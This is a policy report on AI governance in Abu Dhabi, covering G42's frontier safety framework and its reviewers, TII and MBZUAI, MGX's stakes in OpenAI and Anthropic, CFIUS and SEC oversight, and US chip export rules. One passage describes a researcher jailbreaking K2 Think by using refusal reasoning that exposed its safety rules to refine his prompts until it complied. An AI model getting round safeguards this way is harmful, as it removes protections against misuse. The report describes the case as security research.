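The newspaper also linked ToTok's publisher to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. Reuters had reported in January 2019 that former American intelligence staff worked for DarkMatter on Project Raven, which hacked the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials for the UAE. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over hacking for an Emirati company. The court papers did not name the company, but press reports identified it as DarkMatter.

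DarkMatter's founder, Faisal Al Bannai, denied in 2018 that the company carried out such hacking. He now runs ATRC and sits on AIATC. The settlement with the three American employees made some of the hacking public, but it did not decide whether Al Bannai or anyone else in Abu Dhabi was responsible.

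## What safety promises have the developers made, and has anyone checked them?

G42 and TII both promised in 2024 to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on testing models for dangerous abilities. G42 published one in February 2025. TII had not published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and MBZUAI never made the promise. As written, G42's framework compares fairly well with those of the big American developers. But G42's own staff run it, and the two outside groups that have assessed it, SaferAI and METR, both helped G42 prepare it.

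### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists G42 and TII among them, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four more companies joined later, but MBZUAI was not one of them.

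Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists what the framework should contain. A company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If it can't stay below them, it must not develop or release the model. It also has to tell the public how it is carrying out these promises and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

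The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them at the time and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

The text's provisions on a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, fit the UAE badly. They say that, where appropriate, companies should take that government's advice on thresholds, consider its test results and share details with it that are too sensitive to publish. This makes sense if the officials who receive the information have no stake in the company. But if G42 told the UAE government about a dangerous test result, the official who received it could be the national security adviser, who is also G42's chairman.

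### What G42 promised to test

G42 published its framework a few days before the French summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of its text. The framework covers two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that could do far more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage.

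G42 began with a longer list, which included AI systems that operate on their own in specialised fields. It narrowed the list with help from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. G42 says it may add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation in the future.

The testing has several stages. The first is a shortcut that compares G42's new model with another company's model that is definitely below the biological threshold. If G42's model scores lower on the relevant public tests, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too.

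For other models, G42 runs preliminary tests with public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. If these can't rule out a dangerous ability, it moves on to in-depth tests. Its engineers fine-tune the model, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to help with it. For biology, the most ambitious test would compare how well people carry out realistic but safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. For hacking, the model would try to break into well-protected targets in a closed environment. G42 may also test models in Arabic or Hindi if it built them for those languages, which is useful because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages.

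The shortcut saves money and is reasonable for a company whose models are well behind the best. It will become less useful as G42's models improve, because it depends on finding a stronger model that is definitely below the threshold.

The framework also names tests without giving the scores that would cause concern. If a model answered 70 per cent of the biology questions correctly, G42 could call the result worrying or reassuring without breaking its own rules. This weakness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve frameworks they studied, including G42's, at 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds.

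### What happens at each threshold

G42 has four levels of protection. Each level has deployment measures to stop users from misusing a model and security measures to stop thieves from copying its weights.

| Level | When it applies | Deployment measures | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model has minimal dangerous abilities | A published model card, a channel for reporting incidents, staff training | None; G42 may publish the weights |
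| 2 | The model reaches the biological or cyber threshold | Real-time filters on questions and answers, later review of stored conversations, gradual release | Access by role and from approved locations, isolated networks, practice attacks by staff and outside experts |
| 3 | G42 will set a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the first | Simulated attacks with subject experts, detection of unusual use, gradual release | Several people must approve sensitive operations; encrypted weights |
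| 4 | No threshold yet | No measures yet | No measures yet |

G42 must have the Level 2 measures in place before a model reaches either threshold. It must restrict the model's release if it can't achieve the deployment level, and pause work on making the model more capable if it can't achieve the security level. These are the framework's most important promises because they could cost G42 money.

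Level 2 also rules out publishing a model's weights, because its security goal is to make it highly unlikely that criminals or terrorists could obtain them. G42 can therefore release a model openly only if it has placed the model at Level 1. It helped publish the weights of all six Jais 3 models in 2026, so if it followed its framework, it must have concluded that none of them reached either threshold. This is plausible, because stronger models were already available to download. But under the framework, G42 promises the public only a model card with scores on public benchmarks, and the detailed results go into internal reports.

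G42 publicly supports open frontier models and has joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that favour openness. But under the framework, it could not publish the weights of a more capable frontier model if that model was good enough at hacking to cross the cyber threshold. G42 would then have to choose between openness and the framework, and its membership of the alliance does not show which it would choose.

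### Who makes sure that G42 keeps its promises

The Frontier AI Governance Board is the framework's main supervisor. Its four members, whom G42 named in February 2025, are all G42 staff: the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk, the general counsel, and the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, who leads the board. The board reviews risk assessments, investigates breaches and proposes changes to the framework. G42's Executive Leadership Committee has to approve those changes.

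On the four tests of independent scrutiny, the board does well on access, because it receives detailed test results for G42's most advanced models at least every six months. It clearly fails on independence, because G42's management can presumably replace any of its members. The framework gives no role to a risk committee of the company's directors or to any other body above management. If Jackson wanted to delay a model and Peng Xiao wanted to release it, the framework would give Jackson nobody outside management to appeal to.

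G42 also promised four yearly checks:

- an internal audit of whether the company follows the framework
- an external audit of the same question
- an external review of whether the framework itself is good enough
- a public transparency report on its approach to frontier models.

Few developers had promised as much as G42 in early 2025. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX recently made a similar joint promise, agreeing to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. G42 is not part of that agreement, but made its own promise almost two years earlier.

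It is unclear whether G42 has kept this promise. The company planned to introduce the framework in three phases, with the last starting after twelve months, so the first yearly checks should have taken place by early 2026. G42's web page on the framework has the document for download but mentions no revision, audit result or transparency report. G42 never promised to publish audit findings, so an audit could have happened without the public knowing. Transparency reports are meant to inform the public, so a missing one would be harder to excuse.

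Even if the external audits take place, their value depends on details that the framework leaves out. G42 chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. The framework does not specify which records the auditor may see, and the auditor has no power to delay a release. An auditor checking compliance could also confirm that G42 had run every test on its list without assessing whether the tests were any good, although the separate review of the framework might cover that.

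OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, is more detailed. It describes how four outside groups, including METR, will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The rules cover access to a secure site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI invited the assessors, so this is not fully independent either, but G42 could adopt similar rules without waiting for a law.

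The framework also lets employees report breaches anonymously. This matters more in Abu Dhabi than elsewhere because the state auditor's whistle-blower protection may not cover safety concerns. But the reports go to the company, so the channel helps only if management wants to know about breaches.

### How the framework compares with others

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of G42's framework in December 2025. They compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria in four equally important groups. On each criterion, a framework got 0 per cent if it ignored the subject, 50 per cent if it covered the subject moderately well and 100 per cent if nothing was missing. One researcher gave the first scores in each group, and two others checked them for consistency.

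| Group of criteria | G42 | Best framework | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for | 17% | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 18% | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Risk treatment: what it does about the risk | 24% | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% |
| Risk governance: who decides and who checks | 38% | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% |
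| Overall | 24% | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% |

G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta (21 per cent) and Google DeepMind (20 per cent), mostly because of its governance score. On the other three groups alone, it would average about 20 per cent and fall to fifth, behind both companies.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, and ownership was not among their criteria. G42's high governance score is therefore unaffected by the fact that its chairman also leads the council that makes AI policy. The company got 90 per cent each for its risk committee of managers, its promise of external audits and its reporting channels. It got nothing for oversight by directors or any other body.

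G42 also scored 90 per cent for sharing information with other companies and with government, partly because it promised to give the UAE government more detail than it gives the public. That promise deserves less credit as an outside check than it would in most countries, because G42 is so closely tied to the state.

Stelling and colleagues stress that the scores measure promises, not conduct. A company that promised yearly audits and never held one would keep its high mark. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. This could well apply to G42, since a company can easily promise to pause a dangerous model if none of its models is likely to be dangerous soon.

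SaferAI has a conflict of interest too, because it helped write the framework it then scored. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Their comments on G42 are often blunt, and they gave it no credit for ensuring that outside testers can report freely and almost none for dealing with models that escape human control. Still, G42's third place should carry less weight than one awarded by a group that had no part in the framework.

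METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes a simpler comparison, checking the same twelve frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a schedule for testing. G42's framework has all nine, as do only five others, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It already had all nine in METR's earlier version of the comparison, from March 2025. The comparison records only whether each element is present, not how good it is. METR had advised G42 on which dangers to include in its framework.

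The three dangers that companies most often cover, according to METR's lists, are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. G42 covers only the first two. Stelling and colleagues also criticise it for leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons without properly explaining why. The omission is odd because G42 says its Level 2 safeguards are meant partly to block advice on all of these weapons, yet a model's ability to give such advice would not by itself trigger Level 2.

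The lack of independent oversight is not peculiar to the UAE. Stelling and colleagues found it across the industry:

- Seven of the twelve frameworks got zero for internal audit.
- The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero.
- Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25 per cent for a board committee that oversees risk.
- None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

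An American developer with a weak framework still faces other checks, such as a critical press. The largest companies are also subject to California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks its own framework. No UAE law so far would penalise G42 for breaking its framework.

### TII and MBZUAI

TII made the same promise as G42 in Seoul. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said there that trustworthiness and safety had to stay "at the core of the technology's development". But Stelling and colleagues list TII among six signatories that had not published a framework. The others include Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

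TII has one fairly good excuse for not publishing a safety framework. The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and no current Falcon model comes close to that. But TII knew how capable its models were when it signed, and it could have published a short framework explaining that they fell below any sensible threshold. Several other companies behind the leaders, such as Naver and Cohere, published frameworks.

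MBZUAI did not sign the Seoul commitments, so it has not broken them, and they do not cover its K2 Horizon family, the UAE's most capable models. It does not appear in either comparison of published frameworks. G42's framework would not cover K2 Horizon either, since it applies to G42's own models, but it may cover Jais 3, which G42 and MBZUAI built on top of K2 Horizon.

MBZUAI's technical report on the first K2 Think gives the model an average safety score of 0.75 out of 1 across four areas. The model scored 0.89 for staying safe through a conversation, 0.83 for refusing high-risk requests, 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection.

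Such tests mostly measure whether a model refuses requests, while G42's framework focuses on what a model could do if it didn't refuse. For open-weight models, capability matters more than refusal, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. A high refusal score is therefore much less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a chatbot on the developer's own website.

K2 Think's refusals could also be bypassed without extra training. Within hours of the model's release in September 2025, Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI reported that he had jailbroken it. K2 Think showed users its reasoning, which revealed some of its safety rules when it refused a request. Polyakov used each refusal to improve his next attempt until the model complied. He needed no special access to find this serious flaw, but this was one researcher's demonstration, without a success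 rate over many attempts, so we can't tell from it whether K2 Think was easier to jailbreak than its rivals.

### A job for a government institute

Private researchers can find flaws like this one, but they would struggle to run G42's most ambitious tests. A trial in which volunteers do laboratory work with and without a model takes money, biologists and a secure laboratory, and the results may be too dangerous to publish in full. Some governments have set up institutes for this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

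The UAE was not among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. No Emirati body with a role in AI policy has announced plans to test models for these dangers. The federal AI and Data Authority could do this testing, but it would need a wider mandate to examine TII or G42.

An Emirati institute could test models in Arabic, including the Emirati dialect, which foreign institutes may neglect. It could also receive sensitive details that G42 would not want to send abroad. But it would be independent only if its head did not answer to the people who run the developers, and that would be hard to arrange for any institute under Abu Dhabi's control.

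Foreign institutes can test the open models without the developers' permission. The British institute could download K2 Horizon and measure how much it helps with hacking or biology, though it could not make MBZUAI withdraw the model. To test a model before its release, it would need the developer's cooperation. G42's framework leaves that decision to G42, which promises to consult outside experts only "as deemed appropriate".

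## What does MGX own, and what influence does it gain?

MGX owns small stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. It also owns parts of several data centre companies. MGX has not published the size of its stakes in the three AI developers, but it probably held between 1 and 3 per cent of Anthropic when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. A stake of that size brings almost no formal power, because Anthropic's founders and a trust control its board. MGX is more likely to gain influence from the money it could invest next and from its data centres. The US government can examine foreign investments that bring a board seat or access to technical secrets, but it usually does not review small stakes that bring neither.

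### What MGX has bought

The table lists MGX's main AI deals. The dollar figures are totals for all participants, so they are much larger than what MGX paid. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* describes MGX's role in most of the deals.

| Date | Company | Whole deal | MGX's role | MGX's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion round | Investor | Not disclosed |
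| February 2025 | Khazna, G42's data centre company | Sale of a 40% stake by the telecoms group e& | Buyer, with G42 and Silver Lake | Not disclosed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Sale of existing shares at a $500 billion valuation | Buyer | Not disclosed |
| January 2026 | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $20 billion round | Investor | Not disclosed |
| January 2026 | TikTok's US joint venture | New company | Investor with a board seat | 15% |
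| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion round at $380 billion | Co-lead | Not disclosed |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion round at $852 billion | Co-lead | Not disclosed |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion round at $965 billion | Investor | Not disclosed |
| 2026 | Aligned Data Centers, an American company | $40 billion purchase, agreed in October 2025 | Buyer, with partners | Not disclosed |
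| August 2026 | Databricks, a data and AI software company | $5 billion round at $190 billion | Co-lead | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug company | $5 billion round | Investor | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $93.5 billion public offering | Buyer | Probably 1–3% in total |

Several of the dates and sizes come from other accounts. Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX's 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* covers the 2024 OpenAI round, though its title confuses Sheikh Tahnoon with his brother. Your AI Reference (2026), a minor website, gives the month and valuation of the $122 billion round. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the date of Anthropic's February round, and Combs (2026), *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round*, covers the Databricks round.

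A co-lead usually helps negotiate a round's terms and puts in one of the larger sums, but neither OpenAI nor MGX has said how much of the $122 billion came from Abu Dhabi. MGX had a smaller role in Anthropic's May round. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* lists four leaders and six co-leaders, and MGX is not one of them.

MGX also backs the infrastructure these companies depend on. MGX and its partners have committed another $5 billion to expand Aligned. In France, it is planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access.

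### The $49 billion fund

MGX makes some of these investments through MGX Fund I, which closed in 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, above its $45 billion target. In a statement that Reddy reported in Aletihad, MGX said the fund had already invested in 14 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names six of them: OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok, Khazna, Vantage Data Centers and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that MGX paid in a stablecoin linked to President Trump's family. The whole fund would have covered only 40 per cent of OpenAI's $122 billion round.

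MGX's AI fund changed where Abu Dhabi gets its money for AI by bringing in outside investors. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that they include sovereign wealth funds from the region, pension funds and other large institutions. MGX chooses the investments, and the outside investors share the profits. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX aims to have more than $100 billion in assets overall.

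These outside investors could examine MGX in ways that Abu Dhabi's own institutions might not. Investors in such funds normally receive regular accounts and valuations, and a pension fund that disliked what it saw could refuse to join the next fund. But outside investors would mostly ask about returns. They would care about a dangerous model if it threatened the share price, and would probably keep what they learned private.

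### How large is the Anthropic stake?

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. They closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading, and an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had a gain of about $20 billion on shares it had not sold. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) reports that MGX was one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic shareholders.

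MGX has not said how many shares it owns, but its gain allows a rough estimate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 846.8 million shares made up about 5 per cent of Anthropic, so the company had about 17 billion shares, worth about $1.65 trillion at the closing price. A gain can't be larger than the value of the shares, so MGX's stake was worth at least $20 billion, or about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic.

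For a high estimate, suppose MGX had paid the May 2026 price of about $57 ($965 billion divided by 17 billion shares) for every share. Each share would have gained about $40, so MGX would have needed 500 million shares, or about 3 per cent of the company, to gain $20 billion. It bought some shares earlier for much less and some in the public offering for more, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

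The shares closed at $88.91 the next day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). On the same estimates, MGX's gain shrank by $1.7 billion to $4.1 billion in one day. Some of the gain may belong to Fund I's outside investors, depending on which shares the fund holds.

### Votes, seats and information

A shareholder normally gets influence by voting for directors. Anthropic's structure makes this very difficult. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a public offering, describes five classes of share:

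- Class A shares have one vote each. The public can buy them.
- Class N shares have the same claim on profits but almost no votes. They belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- The single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote.
- The single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of the directors.
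- Class E shares go to employees, who can vote on only a few matters.

MGX presumably holds Class A shares, at least from the public offering. Because Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, MGX's share of the Class A votes, perhaps 2 to 5 per cent, is somewhat larger than its share of the company. But Class A shares carry only 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so MGX has about 1 to 2.5 per cent of that vote. The founders can decide the general vote alone. It elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four.

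According to the filing, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share. Its votes then split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a holder with a few per cent of those votes could matter in a close contest.

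OpenAI is still a private company, so outsiders know less about its shareholders' rights. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business, which also limits the influence MGX could gain from its shares.

A board seat brings more influence than a few votes, because directors see internal plans and can question executives. Board observers see and hear much the same but can't vote. MGX isn't always a passive investor. Its chief strategy and safety officer, David Scott, is one of seven directors of TikTok's US joint venture. MGX does not appear to have a director or observer at Anthropic or OpenAI.

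Investors can also negotiate a right to information. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1, including an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle large early investors to financial reports until the company lists. Anthropic's agreement is the best place to check for any special rights MGX had, though it may not include rights granted in private side letters. After a company lists, US rules largely stop it from giving important information to a favoured shareholder without telling everyone else, unless that shareholder agrees to keep it confidential.

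The same documents show how investors can gain power without votes. They include financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, and Google can make as much as $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue. Rijo's list includes no similar agreement with MGX, which seems to have bought little from Anthropic besides shares.

### Future money and data centres

MGX's money could still give it informal influence, because companies that hope it will invest again have a reason to avoid annoying it. Varghese counts the $122 billion round as MGX's fifth investment in OpenAI after its original purchase. If OpenAI's leaders expect to need more money from MGX, they may hesitate before criticising Abu Dhabi or refusing to work with G42.

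The pressure on Anthropic has probably weakened since the listing. Zinner puts the company's proceeds from the offering and a private share sale at about $117 billion after costs. The seven buyers in the private sale were technology companies such as Google and Nvidia, not MGX, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the public offering contained, Gulf News reported. So Anthropic could replace MGX fairly easily. But it has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and may well return to large investors for money.

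An AI company can replace an investor more easily than a data centre owner. It can sell new shares to someone else within weeks, but it can't quickly move its models if the data centre owner raises the price or gives a rival priority. OpenAI already depends on G42 in this way through Stargate UAE, and MGX has an interest in local computing capacity through its stake in Khazna. Abu Dhabi's leaders therefore have more influence over OpenAI than MGX's few votes give them.

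MGX has also backed three competing developers. An investor with access to several rivals' plans could pass information between them, although confidentiality agreements normally forbid this. A shared owner could also support common safety rules, since it gains little if one of its companies takes customers from another by cutting corners on safety. There is no public evidence that MGX has done either. When it joined Anthropic's May round, it said the money would support computing capacity and "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", but that statement does not make safety research a condition of the investment.

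### The argument over Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told staff in a message that the company planned to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich "dictators", but wrote that never letting bad people benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". A year earlier, Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds.

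His main reason was competition. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He would have preferred no American AI company to depend on the region. But since rivals were already taking its money and planning large data centres there, he argued that Anthropic would only weaken itself by staying out.

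Amodei also warned that the unspoken promise of future investment could give Gulf investors soft power, making their later demands harder to refuse. He proposed taking purely financial investments, seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and holding firm if investors asked for more. He remained worried about building powerful AI data centres in the Gulf, because a government can seize a data centre or steal the models inside it, which a shareholder with 2 per cent cannot do.

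The distinction between shares and data centres is sound, and Anthropic's later structure fits it fairly well. The case for needing the money looks weaker in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company's latest valuation was $61.5 billion, and even $131 billion doesn't cover $900 billion of commitments. But by May 2026 so many investors wanted shares that Anthropic could probably have left Gulf funds out. It let in at least two, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority. Zawya reported the Qatari purchase in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

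OpenAI made a more positive case for working with Gulf governments when it launched its programme for countries in May 2025. It argued that American companies should help allies build AI infrastructure so that those allies don't turn to systems from authoritarian rivals, above all China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had attacked this idea in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, warning that AI data centres in Middle Eastern autocracies would let those governments steal models or use the facilities as leverage. His objection applies strongly to Stargate UAE but only weakly to MGX's shares.

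MGX gives financial reasons for investing. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept its average purchase price attractive, and a gain of $20 billion makes that credible. But MGX could also want influence, and Abu Dhabi has openly tried to become a partner that American AI companies need.

### What CFIUS can examine

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that checks foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in businesses that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Large AI developers probably qualify. But the smaller stake must bring at least one of these:

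1. a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
2. access to important technical information that is not public
3. a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

Financial accounts do not count as technical information. If MGX holds 2 per cent of Anthropic with none of these rights, the committee probably could not review the purchase. An investor who wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to give up formal influence. The list does not include informal influence, so the committee could not review a stake just because the company hoped for more money from the investor later.

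Most filings are voluntary. A state-backed investor must file in advance if it takes at least 25 per cent of the votes in such a business and a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the investor. For a fund, the 49 per cent threshold applies to ownership of the fund's general partner. MGX might well meet that threshold if Mubadala does own half of the holding company, but MGX holds nowhere near 25 per cent of Anthropic. The purchase of Aligned is more likely to be reviewed, since MGX and its partners took over an entire American company.

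CFIUS can demand information and impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. CFIUS does well on three of the four tests of independent scrutiny, because MGX's leaders can't dismiss its members, but it fails the fourth, publication. Its cases are confidential by law and its annual reports mostly give totals, so the public may never learn whether it examined a particular MGX deal.

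In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied countries, provided they kept their distance from China and other adversaries. In May the Treasury announced plans for a portal where trusted investors could submit information before they had a deal to review. This could make reviews quicker without making them worse, since the committee would already know who owned the investor. But the committee may also ask a fund that passed easily last time fewer questions about its next purchase. It is unclear whether MGX takes part.

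Even a thorough CFIUS review would reveal little about AI safety. The committee would ask whether MGX could obtain Anthropic's model weights or pass secrets to China. It would not normally ask whether Claude could help someone build a biological weapon, because that danger would exist whoever owned the shares.

### What a stock market listing reveals

Securities law makes more information public. Anthropic had to describe its finances, ownership, contracts and main risks in its S-1, and investors can sue if a company misleads them about something important. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can delay an offering until the company answers its questions. The SEC judges the answers by what investors need to know and does not certify that they are true.

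Anthropic's filing is mixed on safety. It contains warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Lichtenberg reports, but Mowshowitz, who read it closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He also finds that the company's core plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, which is useful for the public to know. Some contract terms stay secret because companies may black out those that are confidential and not material to investors.

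According to Zinner, the filing lists Amazon's share as 14.6 per cent and Google's as 13.4 per cent. It contains much less information about MGX. A US prospectus has to list shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and MGX may be just below that level.

Exact figures for MGX's holdings in Anthropic and SpaceX may be published in February 2027. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter, as Mubadala already does. If the rule covers MGX, as seems likely, its report for the end of 2026 should show how many shares it manages in each company. That would replace the estimate of 1 to 3 per cent, but it would not show what MGX's leaders and Anthropic's executives discuss in private.

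### The chairman's two jobs

Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a meeting of AIATC, the council that makes Abu Dhabi's AI policy, on 6 October 2026. Less than two weeks later, Al Bayan reported that he had chaired MGX's third board meeting of the year, where directors reviewed MGX's investments in Anthropic, Databricks and SpaceX and noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. As chair of AIATC he should ask what rules would be best for Abu Dhabi, but as chair of MGX he should also try to increase the value of its investments, some of which are in companies that work in Abu Dhabi.

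If AIATC considered making developers pass an independent safety test before selling models to the emirate's government, Sheikh Tahnoon would be helping to decide on a burden for a company that MGX partly owns. OpenAI, which signed agreements there in November 2026, might face delays and extra costs under such a rule. A lenient rule might also help MGX get more shares in OpenAI's next funding round. There could also be a temptation for AIATC to treat a developer more harshly if it had refused MGX's money.

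OpenAI's financial motive is small, as with the ADNOC contract. Khazna's is larger because its business depends on how many data centres Abu Dhabi approves and who gets to use them. The conflict is weakest for Anthropic, if it keeps to Amodei's plan of taking Gulf money without building data centres there.

CFIUS can't resolve this conflict, because it protects American national security and has no say over AIATC's rules. The SEC can't make an Abu Dhabi official step aside from a decision, though it can require an American company to tell its shareholders about important risks. Abu Dhabi could deal with part of the problem by publishing MGX's holdings and requiring AIATC members to leave the room when the council discusses a company in which MGX has invested. Four MGX directors sit on the council, including its chairman, so that rule would often exclude more than a third of the members.

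## What conditions does the United States attach to chips and partnerships?

The main American condition is that G42 keep advanced AI chips away from China. The US government can insist on this because American companies design most of the best chips and it controls their export. Until July 2026 G42 needed an export licence, which is permission to send controlled goods to a named buyer on set conditions. Now G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can buy the chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. The published US rules do not require G42 to test its models for dangerous abilities, and they do not stop the Emirati government from using the chips for surveillance at home.

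### Why Washington has leverage

Companies need thousands of specialised chips to train or run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and US export law applies to them even when they ship from a factory in Taiwan. In late 2023 the Biden administration expanded its export controls. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the change effectively barred Nvidia's flagship chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close technology ties with Chinese companies, and American officials worried that the chips could end up in China.

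Abu Dhabi had good reason to accept conditions in return for access. CSIS pointed out after its 2024 visit that China could not match the American combination of chips, models and cloud services at the same scale. But permanently refusing access would also have had a downside for Washington, because Chinese companies were offering Gulf governments AI platforms with few or no restrictions.

### How a licence works

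An American company that wants to ship advanced chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. The application names the goods, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS normally has nine days to pass it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, more senior officials settle the matter, and the president can make the final decision. The process should take no more than 90 days, but difficult cases can take much longer.

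Approval usually comes with conditions. BIS can limit the number of chips, require guards and customer checks, and ask for regular reports. Exporters must keep their records for five years. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE.

A wilful violation of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A civil fine can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, so a $500 million shipment could lead to a fine of $1 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also cut a company off from American goods, which would probably hurt G42 more than any fine.

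Of the four tests of independent scrutiny, BIS does well on independence, because Abu Dhabi's leaders cannot appoint or dismiss its staff, and on power, because it can block chip exports. It does badly on publication, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential and the public rarely sees the licence conditions.

### G42's ties to China

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain American technology or Americans' genetic data through G42.

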